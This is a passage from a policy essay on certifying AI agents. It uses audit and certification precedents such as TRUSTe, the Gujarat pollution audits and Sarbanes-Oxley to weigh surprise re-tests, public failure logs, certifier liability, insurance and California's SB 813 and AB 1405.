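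These failures don't show that firms would do better without certificates. As with AIUC-1, the usual alternative is trusting the operator's own claims, which come with no record of what anyone tested.

Certificates can also lead developers to disclose information they don't publish. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. An issuer can get developers to provide this information by refusing to certify agents without it, provided that enough customers want the certificate.

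The best evidence that certification can improve behaviour comes from an experiment in Gujarat, where factories reduced their pollution once audits became more accurate, even though the experiment did not change the legal limits. Accurate reports mattered there because the regulator could fine a factory or cut off its electricity. In the market for agents, customers would have to provide the pressure by refusing to hire agents that fail the tests. If customers hire any agent with a certificate without checking what it certifies, operators have a reason to buy the cheapest one.

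Careful certification is also harder to provide widely. BBBOnLine examined its applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe, but it issued only 631 privacy certificates in total, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Testing software is easier to automate than reviewing a company, so laboratories that test agents may be able to expand further before their checks become less thorough. But they still need people and time to write realistic new tasks.

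### Surprise tests and published failures

The unannounced checks in Gujarat would be fairly easy to copy. Someone other than the original laboratory could re-test a random fifth of certified agents, using the same configuration and new tasks. The re-test should come soon after the first test, because otherwise a different result might reflect a model update. The operator should not know the date, and the agent should not be able to recognise the test.

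One failed re-test is weak evidence about the laboratory, because 26% of reliable agents fail the 300-task test by chance. Re-testing several agents gives better evidence. If half of the applicants are reliable, about six of every 20 certified agents will fail a re-test when the laboratory tests honestly, compared with about 12 when it passes everybody. These numbers depend on the share of applicants that are reliable, so the re-tester should also submit some agents with known faults to the laboratory.

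Re-tests deter dishonesty only if a laboratory loses enough when it is caught. Suppose it can earn €5,000 by passing an unreliable agent without testing it. If the agent has a 20% chance of being re-tested and a 95% chance of failing the re-test, the laboratory is deterred only if it expects to lose more than about €26,000 when a re-test exposes the false pass. If the re-tester checks only 5% of agents, that figure rises to about €105,000.

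Publishing failures would help customers as well as regulators. Edelman proposed that certifiers publish complaints about the companies they certify, or that a regulator collect them, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. For agents, the public log of attempts could include re-tests, complaints and revoked certificates. The log should show complaints per thousand tasks, because raw totals would be unfair to large operators. A thousand copies of a good agent will produce more complaints than one copy of a bad one.

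A certifier that hasn't revoked a certificate in years deserves suspicion, as TRUSTe's record suggests. But setting a target for revocations wouldn't work, because a certifier could meet it by certifying bad agents and then revoking their certificates.

### Liability, insurance and rules for auditors

TRUSTe's terms barred users from relying on its certifications. An issuer with such terms gets paid for passing an applicant and loses nothing directly if a customer is harmed. Edelman suggested that certifiers should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but noted that similar lawsuits against rating agencies and auditing firms had produced mixed results.

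Making the issuer liable for carelessness is more practical than making it pay for every error. The laboratory would pay if it had skipped tasks, hidden an earlier failure or certified a configuration it never ran, all of which its records could show. If it had to pay for every error, the risk would be far larger than its fee. One copy of a certified invoice agent that pays 30 invoices a day will make about 17 serious errors a year on average, costing €17,000 at €1,000 each. No laboratory could accept that risk for a €5,000 fee, and most of the errors would happen even if the test were perfect.

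Insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to want accurate tests, but it works best when failures are independent. In the example with 80 agents on one model, fair premiums from all 100 firms would total €40,000 a month, so a single shared failure would use up 80 months of premiums. An insurer can hold more capital, buy insurance of its own or limit how many agents on the same model it covers. It can also exclude shared failures, but then the firm is uninsured in the month when its operator is least able to pay. The firm should check for this exclusion before treating an insured agent as safe.

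Regulators have usually responded to bad audits by regulating who may audit and what else auditors may sell. After several accounting scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted what else those auditors could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge in advance, so their pay would depend less on the rating. The company being reviewed still chose its reviewer. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

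A marketplace for agents could go further without a new law. It could collect a testing fee from every operator, assign laboratories at random and pay them the same whether an agent passes or fails. This would require several competent laboratories and someone to set a fee that covers the work. The marketplace also earns money from the agents it admits, so an outsider should run the re-tests.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. It offered developers of certified products some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not deal with agents specifically, but an agent could count as an application. The legal protection is risky because it gives a certificate a fixed value in court, much as the old banking rules gave credit ratings a fixed value.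 If the certifier were lax, the developer would still be protected, and an injured customer would still lose part of their legal remedy.

AB 1405, as introduced, proposed that auditors of AI systems enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to find out who signed a bad report and whether others had complained, but it would not be enough by itself. Gujarat already certified its auditors, required them to hold relevant degrees and limited how long they could work for the same factory, and they still misreported 29% of the readings.
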